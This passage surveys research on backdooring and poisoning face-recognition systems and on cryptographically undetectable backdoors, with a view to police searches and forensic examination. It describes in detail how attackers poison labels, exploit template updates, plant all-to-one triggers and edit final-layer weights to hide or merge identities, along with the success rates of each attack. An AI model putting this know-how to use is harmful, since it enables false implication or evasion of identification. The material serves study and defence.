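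An attacker can also plant an ordinary triggered backdoor by changing only the training labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) does this with a method called FLIP, which it tests on general image classifiers. The attacker first trains a model on data with visible triggers and records how its weights change, then searches for false labels on clean photographs that would change a new model's weights in the same way. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines one such attack, meant to make a model classify trucks with the trigger as deer. Of its 1,500 false labels, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 were "deer", so checking only the truck pictures or only the "deer" labels would miss some of them. Nobody appears to have tried this on face recognition.

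A developer could look for a targeted attack by checking labels directly, as Berghoff and colleagues recommend, but random checks are unlikely to find a few false ones. If 20 of five million labels are false, someone who inspects 10,000 photographs at random has about a 4% chance of finding any. The neighbour check is more promising if the developer applies it to every photograph, because the embeddings of B's mislabelled pictures should be close to those of B's other pictures. It could still fail if the network that computes the embeddings was trained on the same false labels and so places B's face closer to A's.

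### Stored faces that update themselves

An attacker may be able to change what a system stores about one person without access to the training data. Some systems that unlock a phone or a door keep a template, a set of embeddings of the owner's face, and add to it whenever they accept a new image. These updates help the system recognise the owner despite ageing, a beard or new glasses. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed how an attacker can use the updates to add his own face to the template.

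The attacker has one photograph of the victim and, in the main experiment, a copy of the network. He designs a series of coloured glasses. The first pair makes his embedding just similar enough to the victim's for the system to accept it and store it. The victim's template then matches faces slightly closer to his own, so the next pair can disguise him less. Eventually the system accepts him without glasses.

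The number of steps this takes depends on how the system compares a new face with the template. In a one-dimensional example, the victim's ten stored images have embeddings at 0, the attacker's bare face is at 1.3, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1. If the system measures the distance to the nearest stored image, one accepted image at 1 is enough, because the system will then accept anything up to 2. If it measures the distance to the average, that image moves the average only to 0.09. The attacker then needs four images in total, each as far out as the system allows, before the average passes 0.3 and the system accepts his bare face.

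The researchers digitally pasted the glasses onto photographs and tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on each of three networks. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

| Comparison with the template | After 1 image | After 3 images | After 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
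| Nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Learned boundary (a support vector machine) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The victim would probably notice nothing, because the system kept accepting the victim about as often as before. The attack was much weaker when the attacker designed the glasses on a different network from the one in the system. Its success rate after ten images was then only 5% to 30%, mostly because the system never accepted the disguised face.

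Lovisotto and colleagues suggest checking the direction of each update as a countermeasure. Genuine new images differ from the owner's average in various ways, while the attacker's images all lead towards the attacker. The system draws a line from the average to each new image, measures the angle between consecutive lines, and discards the images if the angle is too small. This check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second image. At the chosen setting, it would also wrongly flag about 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and 11% to 15% when the owner had started wearing glasses or sunglasses. An attacker who knew about the check might try to vary the direction.

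This attack would matter for a police search only if the force's software automatically added accepted probes to a person's record. The custody photographs described earlier come from a police camera, so an outsider could not use them to add images to a record. The attack could matter more if the prosecution relies on a face unlock to show who opened a phone. An examiner would then have to inspect the stored template, because the attack does not change the network.

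### Photographs altered for self-protection

Some researchers have proposed poisoning as a way for ordinary people to avoid face recognition. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that slightly alters a person's photographs before they go online. If a company uses the collected photographs to recognise that person, its system should fail on an unaltered picture from a street camera. In the terms used here, the user is the attacker and wants a missed match.

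Fawkes chooses the changes by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

Here *x* is the user's photograph, *x<sub>T</sub>* is a photograph of someone who looks very different, and Φ is a feature extractor. The program looks for a change δ that moves the user's features as close as possible to the other person's, while a limit ρ keeps the change too faint to see. The hidden-trigger attack in the previous section works in much the same way, but Fawkes needs no patch afterwards.

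Shan and colleagues reported that the program protected users more than 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the collected photographs were unaltered, protection stayed above 80% with an extra decoy identity. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reported similar success with a related method, which cut the accuracy of a network known to the researchers to 8% on the protected people. LowKey, a web tool from January 2021, makes the same kind of change but targets several known networks at once, with the aim of working on others too.

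Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that altering photographs before posting them cannot protect people for long. A user cannot change the alteration once someone has copied the photograph, so the company can later choose a network that the alteration does not work against.

The experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, all of one person's online pictures were altered, and a nearest-match search then tried to identify that person from unaltered pictures. This resembles a police search because the extractor was already trained and the altered pictures served as the gallery. With an older extractor, the search failed on 55% to 77% of the protected person's pictures, compared with 8% of other people's.

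The protection disappeared when the researchers trained the extractor on altered photographs, and protected users then had no higher error rate than anybody else. Anyone can produce such photographs by running the public tools on other people's pictures. A separate detector recognised altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

A company could also defeat the tools without knowing they existed. The first version of Fawkes substantially affected only the extractor its designers had used to compute the changes. An update from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target and worked on several other established extractors, but it failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

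Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had used the old version. The second version had fooled one extractor every time, but when half of a person's pictures had the first version's alteration and half had the second's, that extractor made errors on only 6% of searches. Even one unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection. This seems to conflict with the 80% that Shan and colleagues reported for collections in which half the pictures were altered, but the recognition method may explain part of the difference. They trained classifiers on all of a person's pictures together, whereas a nearest-match search needs only one good picture.

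The experiments used tidy celebrity photographs and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. A search counted as a failure unless the right person was ranked first. Police usually look at a list of candidates, so altered photographs would probably protect a suspect even less in a real search.

An attacker who alters gallery or training photographs to exploit one network's weaknesses cannot count on the attack still working after the software changes. A police force that reruns an old search with a newer extractor might find someone whom the earlier search missed. Attacks that file photographs under a false name, with or without a visible trigger, do not depend on such weaknesses. A new network trained on the same uncleaned data could learn the same error, so replacing the software is a weaker safeguard against these attacks.

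## Experiments on models that compare faces they were never trained on

To make two strangers match in a police search, an attacker has to change where an extractor places faces it has never seen. Experiments on face classifiers and random labelling errors do not show whether this is possible, but researchers have tested four kinds of attack that attempt it. In a one-to-one attack, a chosen impostor who wears the trigger matches a chosen victim. A master-key attack makes one person's face match everybody's. All-to-one and master-face attacks use a trigger that anyone can wear.

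### Large-margin training

Ordinary training, as described earlier, moves each photograph's embedding towards the reference point for its name. It has almost no further effect once a photograph is clearly closer to its own point than to the others, so different people can end up close together. Large-margin training demands more separation. ArcFace adds a fixed angle before it calculates the loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

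$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ<sub>y</sub> is the angle between the embedding and the reference point for its own label, and θ<sub>j</sub> is the angle to another person's point. The scale *s* is again 64, and *m* is the margin.

Suppose there are only two names, and a photograph of Ana lies 50° from Ana's point and 70° from Ben's. The cosines are 0.64 and 0.34, so without a margin the loss is practically zero. With a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29°), ArcFace calculates the loss as if the photograph were 79° from Ana's point. The cosine is then 0.20, which gives Ana a probability of about one in 11,000 and a loss of about 9.3. Training therefore keeps moving the photograph towards Ana's point, and it has to come within about 41° before the two names are equally probable. Of two related methods, SphereFace multiplies the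 angle instead, and CosFace subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine.

After training, the developers discard the names and reference points. A backdoor survives only if it has changed where the extractor places faces in the embedding space, so the attacker needs to reserve a region of that space.

ArcFace helps the attack because it pulls all the triggered photographs that the attacker labels with one name into a narrow cone around that name's point. Photographs of two strangers wearing the trigger will both fall inside this cone. If each is within 15° of the point, they are at most 30° apart, and their cosine similarity is at least about 0.87.

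### One impostor and one victim

The one-to-one attack is the closest to the classifier experiments. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, used ArcFace to train FaceNet on nearly 500,000 photographs of 10,575 celebrities. He copied the impostor's training photographs, pasted a checkerboard on the cheek and labelled the copies with the victim's name. He trained a separate network for each ordered pair among 16 people, 240 in total.

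He counted an attack as successful only if the network scored at least 80% on each of four measures: recognising people in general, identifying the impostor as the victim when the trigger was present, recognising the impostor without the trigger, and recognising the victim. His results add up to 94 successes out of 240, or 39%.

The last two measures are stricter than usual. Unnervik found that networks often learned the backdoor but could no longer recognize the impostor or the victim in ordinary images. Errors on one person out of 10,575 hardly affect average accuracy, so a study that reported only accuracy and attack success would have counted some of these networks as successes.

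Attack success varied widely with the people chosen. Attacks on three of the 16 people each succeeded in 11 of the 15 networks in which that person was the victim, while attacks on two others never succeeded. Attacks worked best on people with around 100 photographs each. They also succeeded in 11 of the 12 networks in which both people were Black, but Unnervik suspects this is because the four Black celebrities had between 134 and 492 photographs each, compared with an average of about 50 per person in the dataset.

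He also compared triggers in 20 more networks. A flower tattoo worked in all seven attempts and a checkerboard of similar size in three of five. A small white square worked in one of five attempts, and a small picture of an eyebrow failed in all three. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a discreet trigger is harder to plant.

Both people were in the training set, and Unnervik scored the networks by whether they gave the right name, so his success rates do not directly measure matches between embeddings. But he plotted the embeddings of one successful network, in which the singer James Taylor was the impostor and the actress Regina King the victim. Taylor's photographs with the checkerboard had moved away from his other photographs and close to King's. A system that compared embeddings would probably have matched them to King's too.

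This attack could implicate someone whose custody photograph is ordinary, because only the impostor has to wear the trigger. But the attacker would have to choose the victim before training and get photographs of both people into the training data. The attacker might also need dozens of photographs of each person, since few attacks worked on people with only a small number of photographs.

### A master key

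Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, looked for a backdoor that did not require the attacker to choose a victim in advance. They attacked a Siamese network, which contains two identical copies of a feature extractor, one for each photograph. The network computes the difference between the photographs on each of 1,792 features. Two more layers turn those differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a match.

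The trigger was the attacker's own face, with nothing added. The three researchers took turns as the attacker, each supplying ten photographs for training. In 1%, 2% or 3% of the training pairs, they replaced one picture with a photograph of the attacker and labelled the pair as the same person. The training set had more than 20 million pairs, drawn from 8,077 people.

They then tested whether three new photographs of each attacker would match 5,749 people the network had never trained on. The new photographs came from different cameras and had different lighting and poses.

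| Poisoned pairs | Success with one photograph | Success within three attempts | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 93.5–94.3% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 93.1–94.3% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% | 93.2–94.4% |

In the single-photograph column, the lowest figure in each poisoned row is for a picture taken from the side or under different conditions from the training photographs. One attacker's results held up on frames from YouTube videos, where a single photograph matched 91% to 99% of 1,595 people at the 3% rate. That test is somewhat closer to surveillance, although the network's ordinary accuracy was only about 86%.

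These results provide little evidence about most police searches, because the attacker controlled the whole training process and the backdoor was in an unusual place. Guo and colleagues froze a trained extractor, so the poisoned pairs changed only the last two layers and left the embeddings unchanged. A system that compared those embeddings by cosine similarity would not contain the backdoor.

### Any two people who carry the trigger

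An all-to-one attack puts the backdoor in the extractor. *Effective backdoor learning on open-set face recognition systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack for large-margin models. According to Le Roux and colleagues, the attacker in that paper both poisons the data and changes the training loss, so the attacker has to run the training or control the code. Le Roux and colleagues wanted to know whether poisoning the data would be enough.

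The researchers tested five extractor designs: GhostFaceNetV2, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet. Between them, the models used all three of the large-margin methods described above. In the poison-label version, they poisoned 5% of the training photographs. One trigger was a patch of random colours that covered less than 2% of the cropped face, and another was a faint wave pattern over the whole face.

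Both triggers worked on all five designs. On each of seven test sets, the false match rate for pairs of different people who both carried the trigger was 100.0%. An attacker who can only contribute training data can therefore plant this backdoor, at least when the trigger is digital and the extractor receives a neatly cropped face. In a complete system, the face detector and the liveness check stop many triggered faces before they reach the extractor.

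Accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed in most cases. At a threshold that let through one false match in 10,000, the clean ResNet50 model missed 10.6% of true matches, compared with 11.0% with the patch backdoor and 10.2% with the wave backdoor. GhostFaceNetV2 improved with a backdoor, perhaps because the backdoored versions had extra training. The largest loss was on MobileFaceNet, where missed matches rose from 15.3% to 20.1% with the patch. A buyer who had the clean version might notice that difference, but the higher figure would not look suspicious on its own.

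Clean-label attacks were much less reliable. The table gives their lowest and highest success rates across the seven test sets, and the best result for any master-face attack. It leaves out IRSE50 because that network's clean-label model with the patch never learned to recognise ordinary faces.

| Extractor | Clean-label, small patch | Clean-label, wave over the face | Best master-face result |
|---|---|---|---|
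| GhostFaceNetV2 | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% | 15.2% |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% | 4.7% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% | 3.8% |
| RobFaceNet | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% | 6.3% |

The small patch probably had no effect in the clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. A clean ResNet50 model gets 0.5% of ordinary pairs wrong on the easiest test set and about 9% wrong on the hardest, so a few false matches are expected even without a backdoor. A larger trigger, a patterned mask, succeeded every time on MobileFaceNet even with correct labels, though a reviewer might question why one person wore the same unusual mask so often.

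### Why master-face attacks fail here

Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways to build a master-face backdoor. One was to put triggers on random photographs and shuffle the names among them. The other was to use the altered loss described earlier, which pulls triggered faces towards ordinary ones.

Neither worked well. The best result was 15.2%, from GhostFaceNetV2 in a test that compares frontal photographs with profiles. GhostFaceNetV2 was the weakest of the five designs on ordinary faces and got about 7% of ordinary pairs in that test wrong, so the backdoor may have caused only some of the false matches.

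The geometry of the embedding space helps to explain why a master key worked on a Siamese network but a master face does not work here. A good large-margin extractor places strangers at roughly right angles to each other. An embedding halfway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to both. With *n* mutually perpendicular people, the highest similarity it can have to all of them at once is

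$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This limit is 0.5 for four people and 0.1 for 100. The embeddings of real strangers are not exactly perpendicular, but a similar limit applies. If pairs of strangers in a large gallery have an average similarity of 0.04, no face can have an average similarity of more than about 0.2 to the whole gallery. Even an attacker who can move the triggered face anywhere cannot place it close to everybody.

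The Siamese network does not have this limit because it learns its comparison rule. If the attacker's face has unusual values on certain features, the differences on those features will be large whoever is in the other photograph, and the network's last layers can learn to treat that pattern of large differences as a match. Cosine similarity is a fixed formula, so poisoned data cannot add such an exception to it.

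A master-face attack could still do better if part of the embedding space were crowded. This may be why Le Roux and colleagues observed the highest success rates in the models that had trained least well.

A low success rate in these tests also does not prove that a master face would be harmless in a large search. If it falsely matched one person in 100,000, it would add about 190 wrong candidates to a search of 19 million photographs. The tests could not detect such a small effect because, at the thresholds they used, ordinary pairs produce false matches far more often than that.

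The failed attacks unintentionally created an all-to-one backdoor. When Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on both faces in a pair, the models trained with shuffled names matched between 95.5% and 100% of pairs. Shuffling had given the triggered faces thousands of different names, whose reference points lie far apart. The network could not place the faces near all of those points, and it seems to have grouped them in a separate region instead.

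### How many photographs the attacker must poison

The training set, MS1MV2, contains about 5.8 million photographs of some 85,000 people, so an attacker would have to poison about 290,000 photographs to reach a rate of 5%. Le Roux and colleagues therefore repeated the all-to-one attack at lower rates, using MobileFaceNet and the small patch. They trained the network on batches of 1,024 photographs, adjusting its weights after each batch.

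| Poisoning rate | Poisoned photographs in the training set | Average number per batch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack works almost perfectly with about 2,900 poisoned photographs (a poisoning rate of 0.0005) and fails completely with 580 (a rate of 0.0001). Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When few batches contain a triggered face, the training in between undoes what the network has learned about the trigger. If the poisoned photographs are spread at random, about 40% of batches contain at least one at the higher rate, compared with about 10% at the lower rate.

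That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Lowering the rate also lowers the total number of poisoned photographs, and 580 may be too few to teach the network a general rule. A test with the same 580 photographs and batches five times as large would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested only one network and one trigger, so the threshold could be quite different for others.

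Other attacks have worked at similarly low poisoning rates. The purple sunglasses described earlier needed 57 images out of 600,000 to fool a classifier, a rate of about 0.0001. In Unnervik's experiments, an impostor with 100 photographs contributed about 70 poisoned copies to a training set of roughly 350,000, a rate of 0.0002. His trigger only had to work on one person's face, which is probably easier to learn, and he weighted the training to compensate for differences in how many photographs each person had.

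Even 2,900 photographs would stand out under a single name, because the average person in MS1MV2 has fewer than 70. Le Roux and colleagues recommend large datasets with many people and a limit on the number of photographs per person. The limit would stop the simplest version of the attack, but it might not stop an attacker who shuffles the names, because shuffling doesn't change the number of photographs under each name. Shuffling still produced an all-to-one backdoor, though the researchers tested it only at the 5% rate, where a reviewer would have a good chance of seeing the triggers.

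### The trigger has to be in both photographs

In one of the MobileFaceNet models with shuffled names, an all-to-one attack worked only when the trigger was in both the enrolled photograph and the probe. The model matched 100% of pairs of different people when both faces carried the patch and 0.0% when only one did.

This backdoor therefore cannot implicate someone through an ordinary custody photograph or an ordinary reference photograph in a forensic comparison. The attack might be easier against a gallery of social media pictures, in which people often wear glasses or makeup, but none of these studies tested such a gallery.

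The same result gives some support to the earlier suggestion that an all-to-one backdoor could hide the person who wears the trigger. Strangers' faces sometimes match by mistake, so a rate of 0.0% probably means that the patch moves a face further from ordinary faces than strangers' faces usually are from each other. Those ordinary faces may include the wearer's custody photograph.

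## Backdoors written into finished weights, and proofs about detecting them

An attacker who can edit the finished network can make it match ordinary photographs of two different people, whereas an all-to-one backdoor needs a trigger added to both photographs. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed only the last layer of a face extractor, without retraining it or poisoning any data. The altered extractor either fails to match two photographs of one chosen person or matches photographs of two chosen people. The chosen people's own faces are the trigger, so the photographs contain no added mark for an examiner to find.

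### Flattening the embedding space

The last layer of most extractors is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns the previous layer's output into the embedding. Multiplying it by a second matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten the whole embedding space at once. Zehavi and colleagues flatten the space along one direction. If *x* is that direction, with length 1, an embedding *v* becomes

$$v'=v-(v\cdot x)\,x$$

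In three dimensions, the embeddings are points on a globe, and the similarity of two photographs depends on the angle between their points as seen from the centre. To hide a person, the attacker averages the embeddings of some of their photographs and flattens the globe along that direction. Suppose the direction points to the north pole, and two of the person's photographs lie at (0.17, 0, 0.98) and (0, 0.17, 0.98), about 10° from the pole. Their similarity is 0.97. Flattening the globe onto the plane of the equator removes the third coordinate, which the two photographs had in common, and leaves (0.17, 0, 0) and (0, 0.17, 0). These are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

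People whose photographs lie near the equator are hardly affected, because their third coordinate was already close to 0. On a globe, many photographs would lie between the equator and the poles. In the 512 dimensions of the extractor that Zehavi and colleagues attacked, almost all of them lie near the equator, because any one direction accounts for on average only 1/512 of an embedding's squared length.

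To merge two people, the attacker flattens the space along the line between them. Suppose photographs of person A lie around (1, 0, 0), those of B around (0, 1, 0) and those of a third person, C, around (0, 0, 1). The line from B to A has the direction (1, −1, 0), and flattening the space along it moves both A and B to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their similarity rises from 0 to 1, while C stays at right angles to both.

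Real photographs scatter around these points, and the scatter matters more after merging because both people are now closer to the centre. A similarity of 0.8 between two photographs of A typically drops to about 0.6. To compensate, Zehavi and colleagues stretch the space along the merged direction by a factor of about 1.4.

The attacker needs the model file and some photographs of the chosen people, but no knowledge of the gallery and almost no computing power. Zehavi and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again as a fine-tuned version. Developers often fine-tune only the last layer, so a change there looks normal.

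### How well it worked

The researchers attacked two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the VGGFace2 dataset and one on CASIA-WebFace. They measured ordinary accuracy on LFW, a standard test with 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, and on SLLFW, a harder version in which the different people look alike. Each success rate is an average over 100 attacks. They calculated each change from 90% of a person's photographs and tested it on the rest.

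| Training data and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hiding succeeds | Accuracy after merging two people | Merging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

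In the first row, hiding a person caused about two extra errors in 6,000 pairs, which no buyer would notice.

Merging was much less reliable on SLLFW because lookalikes require a stricter threshold, which some pairs of merged photographs don't meet. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, but a police search of millions of photographs needs a far stricter one. In such a search, merging would probably succeed less often and hiding more often.

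The two merged people do not have to look alike. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time. A police operator would reject that match at a glance, so an attacker who wanted to implicate a rival would do better to merge two people who look similar. The targets were celebrities, whose pictures may have been in the extractor's training data, and the test photographs were not surveillance stills. An ordinary suspect's embeddings might be less tightly grouped, which would make both attacks harder.

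One model can hold several of these backdoors. When the researchers added backdoors to hide ten celebrities, one after another, each attack succeeded between 96.4% and 97.8% of the time, and accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. When they merged four pairs of identities, success ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% and accuracy was 98.98%. They calculated each change without knowledge of the earlier ones, so attackers unaware of each other could all alter the same public file.

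### Checking the altered model

Ordinary photographs of the targeted person trigger this kind of backdoor, so an examiner can test for it without knowing a secret patch. If several known photographs of a suspect did not match each other in the software, the examiner would have found the hiding attack. The same test would probably miss a merged pair, because the suspect's photographs would still match each other. To detect the merge, the examiner would need photographs of the other person, who may be the unidentified burglar.

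Flattening also leaves a trace in the weights. Ordinary training almost always produces a matrix with 512 independent rows. Removing one direction leaves only 511, which a standard rank calculation can detect without a copy of the original. But Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant that restores the full rank. It fills the gap with a direction from the previous layer that carries no information about the target, and they give a geometric argument that the backdoor survives. Comparing file hashes with the published original would reveal that the model had been changed, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash.

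An examiner could look for a new test that catches the variant, and an attacker could then look for a way around that test. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can make a backdoor that no test can detect.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier with two possible answers. An honest company runs the agreed training method. A dishonest company runs another method, which also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a small change to an input that reverses the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two companies' classifiers apart:

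$$\big|\Pr[\text{test flags a backdoored model}]-\Pr[\text{test flags an honest model}]\big|\le \text{negligible}$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security setting similar to the length of a cryptographic key. A gap is negligible if, as *n* grows, it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or 1 over any other fixed power of *n*. An efficient test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

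The result depends on what the tester can see. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. They use a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered classifier divides its input into a message *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a space *σ* for the signature:

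$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\[2pt] h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the original classifier. In a photograph, the signature could be tiny changes in pixel values. Unaltered photographs almost certainly don't contain a valid signature, so *h* and the backdoored classifier give the same outputs for them. A tester who found an input that gave different outputs would have forged a signature.

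The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but secure digital signatures depend on them too, so an expert who rejected the assumption would also have to doubt the signatures that protect software updates and bank transfers.

This backdoor is much easier to find with access to the weights, because the construction does not disguise the part that checks signatures. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the checker always gives the same negative answer on ordinary inputs, which provides no signal for adjusting its weights.

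A signature would also be awkward to use in a police search because it depends on exact values, which video compression and face alignment would change. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes to tolerate small changes, but an attacker would probably still have to edit the digital file instead of wearing something in front of a camera. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classification, with the heavy computation needed to check signatures as its main drawback.

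### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box theorem covers a much simpler kind of network, the random Fourier feature model. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine from the input *x*, using a list of random numbers *g* and a random shift *b*. Training changes only the last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs and classifies the input by whether that sum is positive or negative.

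The dishonest company trains this last layer properly on the customer's own data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. It picks a secret list *s* and draws every *g* so that *g·s* is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding *s* to an input then reverses every unit:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+s)+b)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

For instance, if *g·s* is 3.5, adding *s* moves the cosine forward by three and a half turns, which changes its sign. When every unit changes sign, so does the total, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

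The rigged numbers look like an ordinary random cloud from almost every direction, but along the secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Telling them from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve this lattice problem efficiently, and they base new encryption methods on that belief. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

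With the rigged model, the attacker adds the same *s* to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

These theorems show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would usually not meet their definition of undetectability, because statistical tests can pick up traces of the poisoning. The plain version of the flattening attack does not meet it either, because a rank calculation exposes the change.

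The white-box proof also requires a first layer of random numbers that training does not change. In a face extractor, ordinary training adjusts all of the many layers, and the output is an embedding rather than one of two answers. The proof further assumes that the tester cannot check where the random numbers came from. A customer could prevent this attack by supplying those numbers and verifying that the company used them.

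Newer work has removed some of these limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach from single-layer networks to pretrained classifiers with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which would hold even against a tester with unlimited computing power. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues instead disguised the whole network with a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical.

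The extensions to pretrained models concern classifiers, so someone would have to show separately that they work on a feature extractor used to compare people who were not in its training data. It would be unwise to rely for long on the lack of such a demonstration, given how much the results have advanced since 2022.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this that is meant to do no harm if the model has no backdoor. It works when the model is right about most inputs and a known rule connects the correct answers.

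Suppose the correct answers follow the straight line *f(x)* = 2*x* + 1, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for *x* = 5. The defender queries the model at 1 and 2 instead, gets 3 and 5, and extends the line to *x* = 5 to get 11. Choosing the query points at random makes it unlikely that the attacker has corrupted them, and taking the median of several attempts discards the occasional bad result. With many variables, the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers, so the model must already be very accurate.

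Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of this method work when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no variables such as shallow decision trees. Face recognition has no known rule of this kind, so nobody can use a model's answers about other, randomly chosen people to work out whether two photographs show the same person. The theorems therefore cannot currently be used to clean a face extractor, but the researchers call them preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

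The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input. This can work if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that it fails if the attacker has corrupted everything near the input. The flattening attack seems to do this. It affects nearly every photograph of the chosen person, so noisy copies of one photograph would mostly give the same wrong answer.

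### When the disputed photograph is known

An examiner in a criminal case has the photographs that produced the disputed match, which the customer in the 2022 theorems lacks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks an original model that answers yes or no. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger, and the attacker builds a second model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

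With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender almost always wins if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/*d*.

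The defender's winning strategy is to train fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and take their majority vote on the disputed input. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has about an 18% chance of including an affected one, so most of the fresh models will have learned only from unaffected answers. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

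This guarantee does not carry over to a face extractor. A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the backdoor would have to be extremely rare for the guarantee to apply. The general strategy also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for the full range of logic circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, but an ordinarily trained network may be much easier to defend than the worst case.

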